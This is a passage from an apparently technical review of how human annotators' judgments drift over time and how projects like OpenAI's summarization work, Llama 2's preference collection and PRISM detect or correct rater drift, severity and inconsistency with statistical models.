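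The timestamps are public, so an analyst could compare long and short gaps within the same batch while controlling for how long each student had been away. A project could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning some tweets to be labeled at the same time in separate rooms and others to be labeled on different days.

### Following an annotator whose accuracy changes

When items have correct answers, an analyst can follow a single annotator's accuracy through a session. In CIFAR-10H, a public dataset, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with their accuracy on the second 100. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for 18 workers. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks meant to catch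 careless work.

Only 0.7% of workers had falls this large. If every worker had a steady accuracy of 95%, chance would produce only one or two such falls. Measured accuracy fluctuates more for less accurate workers, so a few of the other falls could also be noise. Counting the workers who *improved* by more than ten points would help estimate how many falls were due to chance.

Mou and colleagues studied three of the 18 more closely. A linear trend would not describe any of the three well. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for around 20 images and then recovered. The third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

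They used these patterns to test a system that learns to defer, meaning that it either classifies an item itself or passes it to a human expert. The best rule is to defer when

P_t(expert is correct | x) ≥ max_y P(y | x)

The left side is the probability that the expert gets item x right at time t. The right side is the probability of the most likely answer, which the system's classifier estimates. If the classifier gives that answer a 90% probability, the system should defer to an expert who is currently right 97% of the time, but keep the item once the expert's accuracy has fallen to 80%. Standard systems leave out t and apply the same rule all session.

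Mou and colleagues built two versions that account for time. One learns a separate deferral rule for each of 50 steps in a sequence. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward between steps and takes as an input whether the expert was right on the last deferred item. With simulated experts who followed the three workers' accuracy curves, the recurrent version raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, 91.5% to 93.7%, and 93.9% to 94.8%. Replaying the workers' real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest was indistinguishable from zero.

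Most of the gain came from the system learning each worker's curve in training. Withholding all feedback on whether the expert was right reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the familiar curve, adding as much as 0.58 points during a temporary drop in accuracy. People running a labeling project wouldn't know a rater's curve in advance, so they should expect gains closer to these smaller figures.

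The system would also need quick feedback on whether the rater was right, which for most labeling work means using seeded items. If it stops sending items to a rater, it can't detect when the rater has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending the rater an item to check.

### Telling fatigue, practice and a moved standard apart

Repeated items can help separate these causes. In the pass/fail Rasch model with a discrimination term, the probability of a pass is σ(φ(θ − ρ)). Fatigue that makes judgments noisier lowers φ, practice that makes them steadier raises it, and a harsher standard raises ρ. The table shows the effect on a weak response (θ = −1) and a good one (θ = 1). The last column is the chance that a rater would give the same response the same verdict twice, averaged over the two responses.

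| Change in the rater | φ | ρ | Weak response passes | Good response passes | Same verdict twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| Noisier (fatigue) | 0.5 | 0 | 38% | 62% | 53% |
| Steadier (practice) | 1.5 | 0 | 18% | 82% | 70% |
| Harsher standard | 1 | 0.5 | 18% | 62% | 62% |

Anchors need to include both good and weak responses. A program that repeated only good responses could not distinguish the tired rater from the harsher one, because both pass 62% of them. The practiced rater and the harsher one would be indistinguishable if it repeated only weak responses. Self-consistency barely changes when a rater's standard moves. It can also mislead, because a rater who gives every response the same label is perfectly consistent.

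The direction of disagreements can also help distinguish fatigue from a changed standard, because a tired rater should disagree with colleagues in both directions, while a rater whose standard has moved should disagree mostly in one. If one of the Setswana students had begun to call mildly negative tweets neutral, most of her disagreements on that boundary would have been cases where she chose neutral and another student chose negative. The published counts combine both directions for all three students, so it isn't possible to tell from them whether agreement fell because of inattention or a moved boundary.

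Response time and run length are easy to monitor because the labeling software already records them, but neither identifies the cause of a change. Practiced raters and bored raters both speed up. Tired raters may slow down, as the lower productivity on longer TOEFL shifts suggests, so an alert for unusually fast work would miss them. It makes more sense to compare raters with their own earlier records and, when one changes sharply, to send that rater extra anchors of both kinds before deciding on a break or retraining.

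## OpenAI's summary labelers: a repeated comparison as a drift check

OpenAI ran into rater drift in an early project on human feedback. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers at first rated outputs from 1 to 10, and their scores tended to drift as they adjusted to the changing model's outputs. OpenAI switched to asking labelers which of four outputs was best.

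The changing model also made the project's benchmark items less useful as a check. The labeling company, Scale AI, mixed these items, on which several trusted labelers had agreed, into the ordinary work. They came from the original model, so labelers could not tell them apart at first, but they could once training had changed the model's outputs. Labels went into training almost immediately, and the team often discovered a fall in quality only after a training run ended. On summaries of Reddit posts, a labeler and a researcher picked the same best summary out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% by chance.

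*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes OpenAI's next summarization project, which collected labels in large batches and kept in closer contact with the labelers. The project also included one of the early documented checks for common drift in RLHF.

### How the project trained and monitored its labelers

Labelers compared two short summaries of a Reddit post. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

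The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early hires, and wrote instructions. New labelers received paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. Most other comparisons had only one labeler. The researchers occasionally did the task again to measure their agreement with each labeler, and they dismissed the weakest performers.

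Labelers agreed with researchers on about 73% of the training comparisons and with one another on 72%, where random choices would give 50%. Two researchers also agreed only 73% of the time on the subset they had labeled most, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the difficulty of the task. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports average agreement of about 63% in an Anthropic project that did not filter workers by agreement. Those workers judged open-ended conversations, so the lower agreement may have little to do with the lack of filtering.

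Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent errors would produce about this much improvement. If each labeler and researcher picks the better summary 83% of the time, two people agree on 72% of comparisons, and a majority of three labelers agrees with a researcher on 78%.

A majority vote does not correct drift that labelers share, and can enlarge it. If labelers come to like longer summaries, and each one's chance of picking the longer of two rises from 50% to 60%, a majority of three will pick it 65% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues more generally that shifts in one direction can survive aggregation and enter the reward model. It proposes tests for such shifts but does not measure any.

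High agreement can also come from discussion. Researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with each other, and the labelers had a shared chat room for difficult cases. Discussion may well improve labels, but it can also shift everyone's standards in the same direction.

### The repeated comparison

Stiennon and colleagues expected "labeler drift" both from new hires and from existing labelers gaining experience. To detect it, they included comparisons between a supervised baseline's summary and the reference summary in most batches. The baseline was a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, and the reference was the summary the Reddit user had written for their own post. If labelers chose the reference more or less often over time, their preferences had probably changed. Stiennon and colleagues report that this rate stayed relatively constant, "within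 noise", but give neither the rates nor the number of comparisons in each batch.

This check resembles trend scoring, except that it held the two sources of summaries fixed, while the posts could differ from batch to batch. When a post was new to labelers, they could not repeat an earlier answer from memory. The check also needed almost no extra labeling, because the same comparisons trained the reward model. About 20,000 of the final reward model's roughly 65,000 labels compared a reference summary with one from the project's four main baselines.

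With n comparisons in each of two batches and a preference rate of p, the standard error of the difference between the batches is

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 comparisons per batch and a rate near 50%, this standard error is 5 percentage points, so only a shift of about 10 points or more would be distinguishable from noise. The usual significance test would detect a true shift of 10 points only about half the time. The table shows how detection improves with larger batches.

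| Comparisons per batch | Standard error of the difference | Smallest observed shift that is significant | True shift detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0 points | 9.8 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 3,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

"Within noise" could therefore mean that the labelers' preferences hardly moved, or that they moved by several points but the batches were too small to show it. A reader can't tell which without the batch sizes.

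Fitting a trend line through all the batches helps if the drift is steady. With eight batches of 200, it reduces the standard error of the total change to 3.8 points, from 5 points when only the first and last batches are compared. Repeating identical pairs would also help, but only a little, because people's choices between similar responses are so noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Most of the changes were probably random error, since few people would revise their taste in three days. At that level of consistency, repeating 200 identical pairs would give a standard error of 4 points.

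### When the baseline changes

The check requires a fixed baseline, but the project replaced its baseline several times as its models improved. The training data include 5,404 comparisons of references with the first baseline, 12,779 with the second, 438 with the third and 1,335 with the fourth. The first baseline had 750 million parameters, and the others had 1.3 billion.

If labelers preferred the reference 65% of the time against one baseline and 60% against the next, the new baseline might be better or the labelers might have changed. This is the same identification problem as in essay scoring. A project can solve it by using both baselines for at least one batch, so that the same labelers judge both over the same period.

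The check was also probably weakest late in the project, when drift would have had the most time to build up, because over 90% of the comparisons involve the first two baselines. If the 438 comparisons with the third were split evenly between two batches, only a shift of more than 9 percentage points would have been statistically significant.

The project retrained each reward model on all the labels collected so far. If the labelers' standard had drifted late in the project, the final model would have learned a mixture of the old standard and the new one. The old standard would have had more weight, because about two-thirds of the final model's labels were already in the training data for the second of the four generations of reward models.

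### Shifts that leave the rate unchanged

As in essay scoring, opposite drifts can cancel. If half the labelers go from choosing the reference 50% of the time to 60%, and the other half drop to 40%, the pool's rate stays at 50%.

The rate also misses any change in a criterion on which the two kinds of summary don't differ. Length is a realistic example. Suppose labelers choose between A and B according to

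P(A preferred) = σ(quality gap + w × log(length of A / length of B))

where w is how much they care about length. If the baseline's summaries are as long as the references they imitate, the logarithm is zero and w has no effect. But if a newly trained model writes summaries 20% longer than the references, and the two are otherwise equally good, raising w from 1 to 2 increases the new model's share of choices from 54.5% to 59%. The drift check would stay flat while the new model appeared to improve.

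This kind of drift could have affected the project's main result, because its models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries than the references. Stiennon and colleagues found that controlling for length lowered the rate at which labelers preferred the models' summaries to the references by about 5 points, to about 65% for the larger model. That correction accounts for labelers' average preference for length, but it doesn't test whether that preference changed. A better drift check would include several kinds of anchor pair, such as a long summary against a short one and an accurate summary against a fluent one.

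Inattention is also hard to detect when labelers choose the reference about half the time, because a labeler who starts choosing at random will pick it at nearly the same rate. If labelers normally chose the reference 70% of the time, fatigue that halved their log-odds would lower this to 60%. In the project's final evaluation, labelers preferred the largest supervised model to the references 43% of the time, and the same loss of attention would raise this only to 46.5%. Near-even pairs are good for detecting a change of taste, but a project also needs some pairs with a clear winner to detect carelessness.

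### Turnover and the released data

Changes in the labeler pool can look like drift. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, counted 53 labelers in the training part of the project's released data and 63 in the test part, with only 40 in both. If the rate had moved, OpenAI's team would have needed to know whether the same people had changed or different people were doing the work, since the first might call for retraining and the second for better onboarding.

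Turnover also makes the simple standard error too small. A few people did much of the labeling. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) reports that the five busiest each contributed at least 5,373 training comparisons. Suppose ten labelers share each batch equally, their personal rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, and ten new people take over for the next batch. With 200 comparisons per batch, the standard error of the difference is 6.1 points, while the simple formula gives 5. With 2,000, it is 3.9 instead of 1.6, so collecting more comparisons from the same few people reduces the error much less than the simple formula implies.

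Anyone can now look for drift in individual labelers in these data. The documentation, OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), shows that each comparison comes with an anonymous labeler ID, a batch label and the sources of both summaries. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or timing information needed to check whether preferences are stable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, still lists the effect of repetitive labeling on a person's preferences as an open question.

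An analyst could estimate a separate trend for each labeler while allowing for the change in baselines, but the results would be rough even for the busiest labelers. If 30% of a labeler's 5,373 comparisons were between a reference and a baseline, as in the training data overall, the labeler would have made about 1,600 such comparisons, or 200 in each of the eight batches that supplied the training data. Each labeler's batch-to-batch changes would then be as uncertain as those in the first row of the table above.

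### Adjusting the project's news ratings for severity

The project's labelers also rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A rater's severity affects these ratings, although it cancels out in pairwise choices. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed the ratings to see whether differences between raters had distorted the ranking of the models. Their data have 6,312 ratings by 15 raters, covering 639 articles and 19 systems. The systems include the human-written references and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences.

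In their many-facet Rasch model, most raters' severities were near zero, but Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10's thresholds were also widely spread for many systems, a sign of centrality. Unlike most of the pool, Raters 4, 10 and 12 did not give many 7s. Without expert scores, we can't tell whether these three were too harsh or the others too generous.

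The adjustment changed the ranking. On raw averages, the best model was T5, trained on news summaries. Another model trained on news summaries came second, and the larger of the project's two main human-feedback models, with 6.7 billion parameters, came third. Once the analysis accounted for raters' severity and centrality, the two human-feedback models ranked highest, above T5 and the human-written references. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores give a misleading comparison of the models, and that some looked strong only because lenient raters had scored them.

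The size of the change makes this explanation doubtful. Stiennon and colleagues reported average overall quality scores of 5.92 for T5 and 4.86 for the smaller human-feedback model. Severity alone could close that gap only if the smaller model's raters were, on average, about a point harsher than T5's. That would require a very uneven assignment of raters, yet Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. If so, harsh raters lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Some raters must have scored incomplete sets, because 639 articles with 19 summaries each would need at least 12,141 ratings, almost twice the actual number. Checking which raters scored which systems would show how much uneven assignment could have distorted the comparison.

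Part of the change also appeared in a simpler statistical model with no rater terms, where the larger human-feedback model moved from third place to second. The statistical model converts scores to logits, where a step from 6 to 7 can count for more than a step from 4 to 5, so it can reorder systems whose averages are close.

More seriously, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each system, so each fit has its own zero point. Suppose two systems are equally good, at θ = 1.0. Raters with severities of −0.5 and 0 score the first, and raters with severities of 0 and 0.5 score the second. If each fit sets the average severity to zero, as is common, the first system comes out at 1.25 and the second at 0.75. The adjustment removes none of the advantage the first system gets from its more lenient raters. In a single fit, the shared rater would link both systems to one scale,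 and they would come out equal.

The evidence about the larger human-feedback model has the same problem. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish interpret its raters' high estimated severities as harsh scoring, but a separate fit can't distinguish harsher scoring from weaker summaries.

They did try a joint model with a term for each system but could not estimate it, possibly because each summary belongs to only one system. Adding c to a system's term and subtracting c from the quality of all its summaries would then leave every prediction unchanged. If that was the problem, an analyst could drop the system term, fit all the summaries together with one severity per rater, and then average the estimated qualities by system.

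The data are also thin for such a detailed model. There are about 22 ratings for each combination of rater and system, and each fit has to estimate that rater's severity and six thresholds from them. Most scores are near the top of the scale, so they provide little information about the lower thresholds. Only 371 summaries had ratings from two or more people. Agreement on these was poor to moderate, with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.31 for coherence and up to 0.50 for accuracy.

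Adjusting for length also favors the human-feedback models. Their news summaries were about half as long as T5's, and raters tended to give longer summaries higher scores. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that, after controlling for length, the larger model's summaries rate higher than the human-written references, and that the model nearly matches T5 at similar lengths. These results support the view that raw averages understated the model's quality, but they show an effect of summary length and don't measure rater severity.

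Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept, and it is more convincing as a way to find raters like Rater 10 than as a new ranking of the systems. The analysis also doesn't account for time. If a rater grew harsher partway through and scored some systems mainly before the change and others mainly after it, the drift would look like a difference in quality between the systems. The released news ratings also include batch labels, so if the batches cover different periods and share enough raters and systems, an analyst could test for this by estimating each rater's severity in each batch.

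## Llama 2's weekly preference batches

OpenAI's summary project kept one kind of comparison fixed so that its team could notice if labelers' preferences shifted. Meta collected far more preference data for Llama 2-Chat, a family of chatbots it released in 2023, and almost everything about the work changed from week to week. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last.

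Annotators wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model, and had to pick one. They marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Helpfulness and safety were separate tasks with separate instructions. Meta trained new versions of the chatbot as the labels came in and used the latest versions to generate the next responses, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on text unlike its training data.

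Over the 14 weeks, "significantly better" ratings became rarer and near-ties became much more common. Touvron and colleagues attributed this to improvements in the models, since annotators increasingly had to choose between two equally good responses.

### More similar responses or more cautious raters

Meta's explanation for the increase in near-ties requires the gap in quality between the two responses in a pair to shrink. Better responses alone would not shrink it, because both responses could improve by the same amount. It could shrink if successive versions of the model differed less and less.

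More cautious annotators would produce the same trend. Suppose the lead that annotators perceive for one response over the other follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. They call a lead of more than 3 "significantly better", 1.5 to 3 "better", 0.5 to 1.5 "slightly better", and anything smaller a near-tie. Here are two ways in which the ratings could then change:

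| Situation | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early batch | 13% | 32% | 35% | 20% |
| Perceived leads shrink by a quarter | 5% | 27% | 42% | 26% |
| Same leads, thresholds a third higher | 5% | 27% | 42% | 26% |

The last two rows are identical, so the ratings alone can't show which change happened. This is the identification problem again, with strength thresholds instead of severity.

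Several other things changed over the same weeks. Meta kept adding annotators, and the existing ones became faster with practice. Meta also told annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. The average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens (words or parts of words), and the average example, including the earlier conversation, from 547 to 1,008. Longer texts are probably harder to compare, which could make annotators less sure of their choices even if the responses differed as much as before.

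Repeated pairs could have shown whether the responses or the annotators had changed, but the paper doesn't mention any in its account of how Meta collected preferences and selected annotators. In the example above, the team could have shown annotators a random sample of old pairs again in the last week. The share rated "significantly better" would have stayed near 13% if only the new responses had changed, and fallen to 5% if the annotators had become more cautious. With 500 pairs judged in each period, the standard error of the difference is under 2 percentage points. Those 500 repeats would have been 0.2% of the last batch. The sample has to be random to avoid regression to the mean.

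Meta had something close to a set of anchors. Annotators had to pass several tests before they started, and one required them to match the Meta team's judgments on more than 26 of 31 questions. Giving the same test again after two months would have taken little effort. Thirty-one answers are too few to judge one annotator reliably, but 200 annotators would supply 6,200, enough to detect a small shift in the whole pool.

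Agreement on which response was better would also have helped show whether the annotators or the responses had changed. If annotators become more cautious about using the word "significantly", they should still choose the same responses and agree with each other as often as before. If the responses become more similar, agreement should fall. In Meta's later human evaluations, agreement was lower when the two models were closely matched. However, Touvron and colleagues don't report agreement for each weekly batch, and a fall could also mean that annotators had become careless.

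### How preference strength enters the loss

A change in how annotators use the strength labels can affect training even if they never change which response they choose. Meta added a margin, m, to the usual loss for training a reward model:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

In one version the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near-tie. A second version used 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A larger margin trains the reward model to put the two rewards further apart. If the chosen response's reward is already higher by 2, the loss without a margin is only 0.13, so further training widens the gap very little. With a margin of 3 the loss is 1.31, and training keeps pushing the rewards apart.

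Suppose nine out of ten annotators prefer response A, and all of them give the same strength label. Without a margin, the loss is lowest when A's reward is 2.2 higher than B's. With the larger margins, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 5.1 if the label is "significantly better" and 4.1 if it is "better". If annotators grow more cautious and switch from "significantly better" to "better", this gap shrinks by about one unit, even though they choose A just as often.

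The final helpfulness model trained on all the helpfulness batches, so it would have learned a mixture of any early and late standards. Across helpfulness and safety together, the last seven batches contain 80% of the comparisons, so the late standard probably had far more weight. (In OpenAI's project, most of the labels came early.)

A team worried about this could leave out the margin and lose little overall accuracy. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the reward model scored the annotators' preferred response higher 62.5% of the time without a margin, 63.0% with the small one and 62.9% with the large one. However, the large margin raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, which may matter more, since a wrong reward does the most harm on those pairs.

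### What cancels in a paired comparison

Rater severity is much less of a problem than strength thresholds. Suppose a rater has severity ρ, so that a response of quality θ seems to them to be worth θ − ρ. When they compare two responses, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ((θA − ρ) − (θB − ρ)) = σ(θA − θB)

The rater's severity, ρ, is subtracted from both responses, so it cancels. Neither its size nor a change in it affects the choice, even if every rater's severity changes together. Preference labels are therefore protected against common drift in severity, which is the hardest kind to detect in essay scores. But the choices also contain no information about severity, so a team that collects only preference labels can't tell from them whether its raters have become harsher.

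The cancellation requires the rater to be equally harsh on both responses. A rater who has become harsher only about factual errors subtracts more from the response that has more of them. A fuller model includes this and two other kinds of change:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(φ[(θA − θB) + w(zA − zB)] + b)

Here φ is the rater's sensitivity to differences, which falls when they are careless. z measures some feature of a response, such as its length, and w is the extra weight the rater gives it. b is a bias towards the response in A's position on the screen. The table shows what happens to a response with a lead of 0.4 logits:

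| Change in the rater | Log-odds for A | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 logits harsher on both responses | 0.4 | 60% |
| Sensitivity halves | 0.2 | 55% |
| Favors the left side by 0.3, A on the left | 0.7 | 67% |
| Favors the left side by 0.3, A on the right | 0.1 | 52% |
| Rival gains 0.6 for its length | −0.2 | 45% |

Carelessness moves the better response's share of the choices towards 50% but never past it, so that response still comes out ahead with enough labels. A change in how raters weigh criteria can reverse the order, and collecting more labels from the same raters would then only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Agreement rates don't distinguish the two, because in both cases the choices split 55 to 45 and two independent raters would agree just over 50% of the time.

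Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because software can put each response on a random side. In the example, A then wins 60% of the time overall, as it would without the bias. But randomization doesn't fully protect against a strong bias. A rater who favors the left by 2 logits picks A only 54% of the time on average, which looks like carelessness.

Some projects let raters declare a tie. Suppose raters do so whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold, and that threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.5 logits. For a response with a 0.4-logit lead, ties go from 10% to 24%, but its share of the remaining votes barely changes, from 61% to 62%. The project loses labels on close pairs, but the drift doesn't bias the remaining labels much. However, the tie rate would mislead an analyst who used it to measure how similar two models were, as with Meta's near-ties.

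Of all these changes, raters giving some feature a new weight is the most dangerous for training, because it can change which response wins and the whole pool can share it. Meta's data would be a good place to look for this change, since the responses grew more than 60% longer. In a later human evaluation, Touvron and colleagues found no trend in Llama 2-Chat's win rate as the total number of words increased. That total combines the prompt and the generated text, so the result doesn't show whether annotators favored the longer of two responses, or whether that preference changed over the 14 weeks.

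### How examinations monitor judges who compare scripts

Some school assessments also rely on paired comparisons, a method called comparative judgment. Judges see two students' scripts side by side and decide which is better, and a model like Bradley–Terry uses all their decisions to put the scripts on one scale. Because a judge's severity cancels out when comparing two scripts, these programs don't need to measure it. They look instead for judges whose decisions don't fit that scale.

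One suitable measure is outfit, which analysts use to find erratic essay raters. If the scale gives the better script a 90% chance of winning, a judge who picks it contributes (0.1)² / 0.09 = 0.11 to the average, and one who picks the other contributes (0.9)² / 0.09 = 9. A judge who behaves as the model predicts averages 1. If a judge's sensitivity halves, they pick the better script only 75% of the time, and their average rises to 2.3.

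The same judge is almost impossible to detect on close pairs. When the better script has a 60% chance of winning, halving the judge's sensitivity raises the average only from 1 to 1.04. If the responses in Llama 2's later batches did become more similar, careless annotators would have become harder to catch as the batches reached their largest size, unless Meta kept some pairs with a clear winner in every batch.

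Chatbot developers also have less to compare an annotator with. In comparative judgment, different judges usually see each script in many pairs, so its place on the scale is fairly well known. A chatbot response may appear in only one pair, judged by one annotator. The team could compare the annotator's choices with the reward model's predictions instead, but a model that predicts Meta's helpfulness choices only 63% of the time is a weak standard, and its predictions get worse as the chatbot changes.

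Misfit also can't reveal a change that all the judges share. If they all start to reward length, the long scripts move up the scale, but every judge's decisions still fit it. To compare standards between years, an examination would have to include some of last year's scripts in this year's pairs.

### Repeated items without an answer key

Validity papers need a correct score, which is hard to establish for a matter of taste. Repeated items avoid this problem because each rater's scores can be checked against their own earlier ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeats in PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 people talked to chatbots and scored the responses from 0 to 100. They found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

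In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the response and the model were exactly the same. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, averaging 35. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

These striking examples don't show how consistent people usually are. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the average gap of 35 describes the worst repeats. Calculating how often such gaps occur would require the number of exact repeats with similar scores. They also report the size of the gaps but not their average direction, which would help separate drift from random error.

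Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by cause. They called 25 of them non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real opinion, and 14 constructed preferences, meaning the person made up a judgment on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. Four looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. Every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude, but this partly follows from their definition of a non-attitude, which depends on the content giving no basis for a preference.

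PRISM's scores are also absolute, so some of the inconsistency could disappear in paired comparisons. A person who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may be using the scale differently, and might still prefer that greeting to the same alternative both times.

A planned check gives clearer results. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers each read 1,000 sentences from scientific papers, in two batches of 500, and marked whether the phrase "rather than" annoyed them. In each batch, 40 early sentences reappeared later under new identifiers, giving 80 hidden repeats per person.

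The first annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats (76%) and the second to 67 (84%), although the two agreed on only 74% of the sentences. Both self-consistency rates are higher than the 68% in the small study of paired AI responses mentioned earlier, but most sentences here were easy cases that annoyed nobody. Few repeats moved into or out of "annoying". The first annotator moved three in and four out, and the second moved two in and none out.

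The second annotator may still have drifted. This annotator marked 5.6% of the sentences from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch (about 14 of 250) and 10.0% in the second (about 40 of 400), which the annotators labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. A jump this large would happen by chance roughly one time in twenty.

The hidden repeats could not confirm it, because each sentence was repeated within the same batch. Detecting a change between batches would have required repeating some sentences from the first batch in the second. Even then, 80 repeated sentences would have been too few. If seven labels moved into or out of "annoying", as they did for the first annotator, the standard error of the net change would be √7 / 80, or 3.3 percentage points, so a real rise of four or five points would often look like noise.

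The first annotator also reported finding the phrase more irritating as it recurred, and noticing patterns that had not stood out before. Zamaraeva and colleagues compare this to sensitization, in which a response gets stronger with repetition. If people who compare chatbot answers react the same way, a phrase that helps a response win in the first month could count against it by the third. In the model above, this is a change in w, the kind that doesn't cancel.

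Preference projects can learn more from repeated comparisons by swapping the positions of the two responses. A rater who picks the left response both times may be choosing by position. This check is only useful over many repeats, because a rater who finds the responses equally good will also pick the same side half the time.

### Strain that many raters share

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes sustained stress as a cause of changing weights. It hypothesizes that stressed raters come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, and that mirror the user's feelings before giving advice. The stress could come from distressing prompts in the preference task or from safety labeling that the same workers do at other times.

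A common objection is that a few stressed raters would disappear in a large average. Suppose a fraction f of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of preferring the sympathetic response by δ. The overall chance of preferring it becomes

p = p₀ + fδ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the shift is 3 percentage points. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce it, since the same share of the new labels comes from strained raters. Averaging doesn't cancel their errors because they are all in the same direction.

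This is true even if the raters never influence one another. If raters who work for the same vendor also tend to shift together, the average shift doesn't change, but it becomes harder to measure. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same cluster, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

Training can make a small shift larger. Moving a preference from 50% to 53% raises the fitted reward gap by about 0.12. Fully optimizing the chatbot against that reward then multiplies the odds of the sympathetic response over the other one by exp(0.12 / λ), where λ is the penalty for moving away from the original model. The factor is 1.13 when λ is 1 and 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

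These numbers are all illustrative, and the hypothesis is untested. Most evidence that data workers suffer psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and little comes from preference ranking. For the hypothesis to hold, strain must also change which responses raters prefer, because a stressed rater who is just harsher on every response still picks the same winners.

The paper makes five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for validating responses should grow with their cumulative exposure to disturbing content. Testing this requires individual work histories that only companies and their vendors have. Most of the other predictions concern the finished chatbots, which should, for example, be unusually sympathetic on prompts about trauma or loneliness and ordinary on neutral questions. Such results would be weak evidence about raters, because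 a company can also train a chatbot to be sympathetic on purpose.

A labeling company could test the idea more directly with repeated pairs. It could randomly assign some raters to a week of distressing material and others to ordinary work, then show both groups the same pairs, each with one response that validates the user at once and one that moves sooner to advice. Detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time would take about 4,400 independent judgments per group, and more if judgments by the same rater are correlated. A smaller trial would be a sensible first step, since detecting the 15-point shift assumed for the strained raters themselves would take fewer than 200 judgments per group.

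### Correcting each rater's scale with shrinkage

When a project collects scores as well as choices, it can also estimate how each rater uses the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this with a method called per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It starts with an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's preferences, then relates the model's reward r to the score that rater j gives:

score = α_j × r + β_j + error

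The offset β_j is high for a lenient rater and low for a severe one. The slope α_j is small for a rater who squeezes all their scores into a narrow range, which is one form of centrality. The method estimates both from the rater's own scores, then pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the squared standard error of this rater's estimate. Suppose offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points across raters, and a new rater seems to be 12 points more lenient than average, with a standard error of 10. Then ω is 0.5, and the method treats the rater as 6 points lenient. With four times as many ratings, the standard error falls to 5, ω rises to 0.8, and the correction becomes 9.6 points.

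Raj tested the method on PRISM with 1,394 raters. A single scale for everyone predicted held-out scores with a typical error of 25.5 points. Separate scales without shrinkage reduced the error to 23.7, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.3, 8.6% below the single scale. The method needed at least five ratings per person to be worth using.

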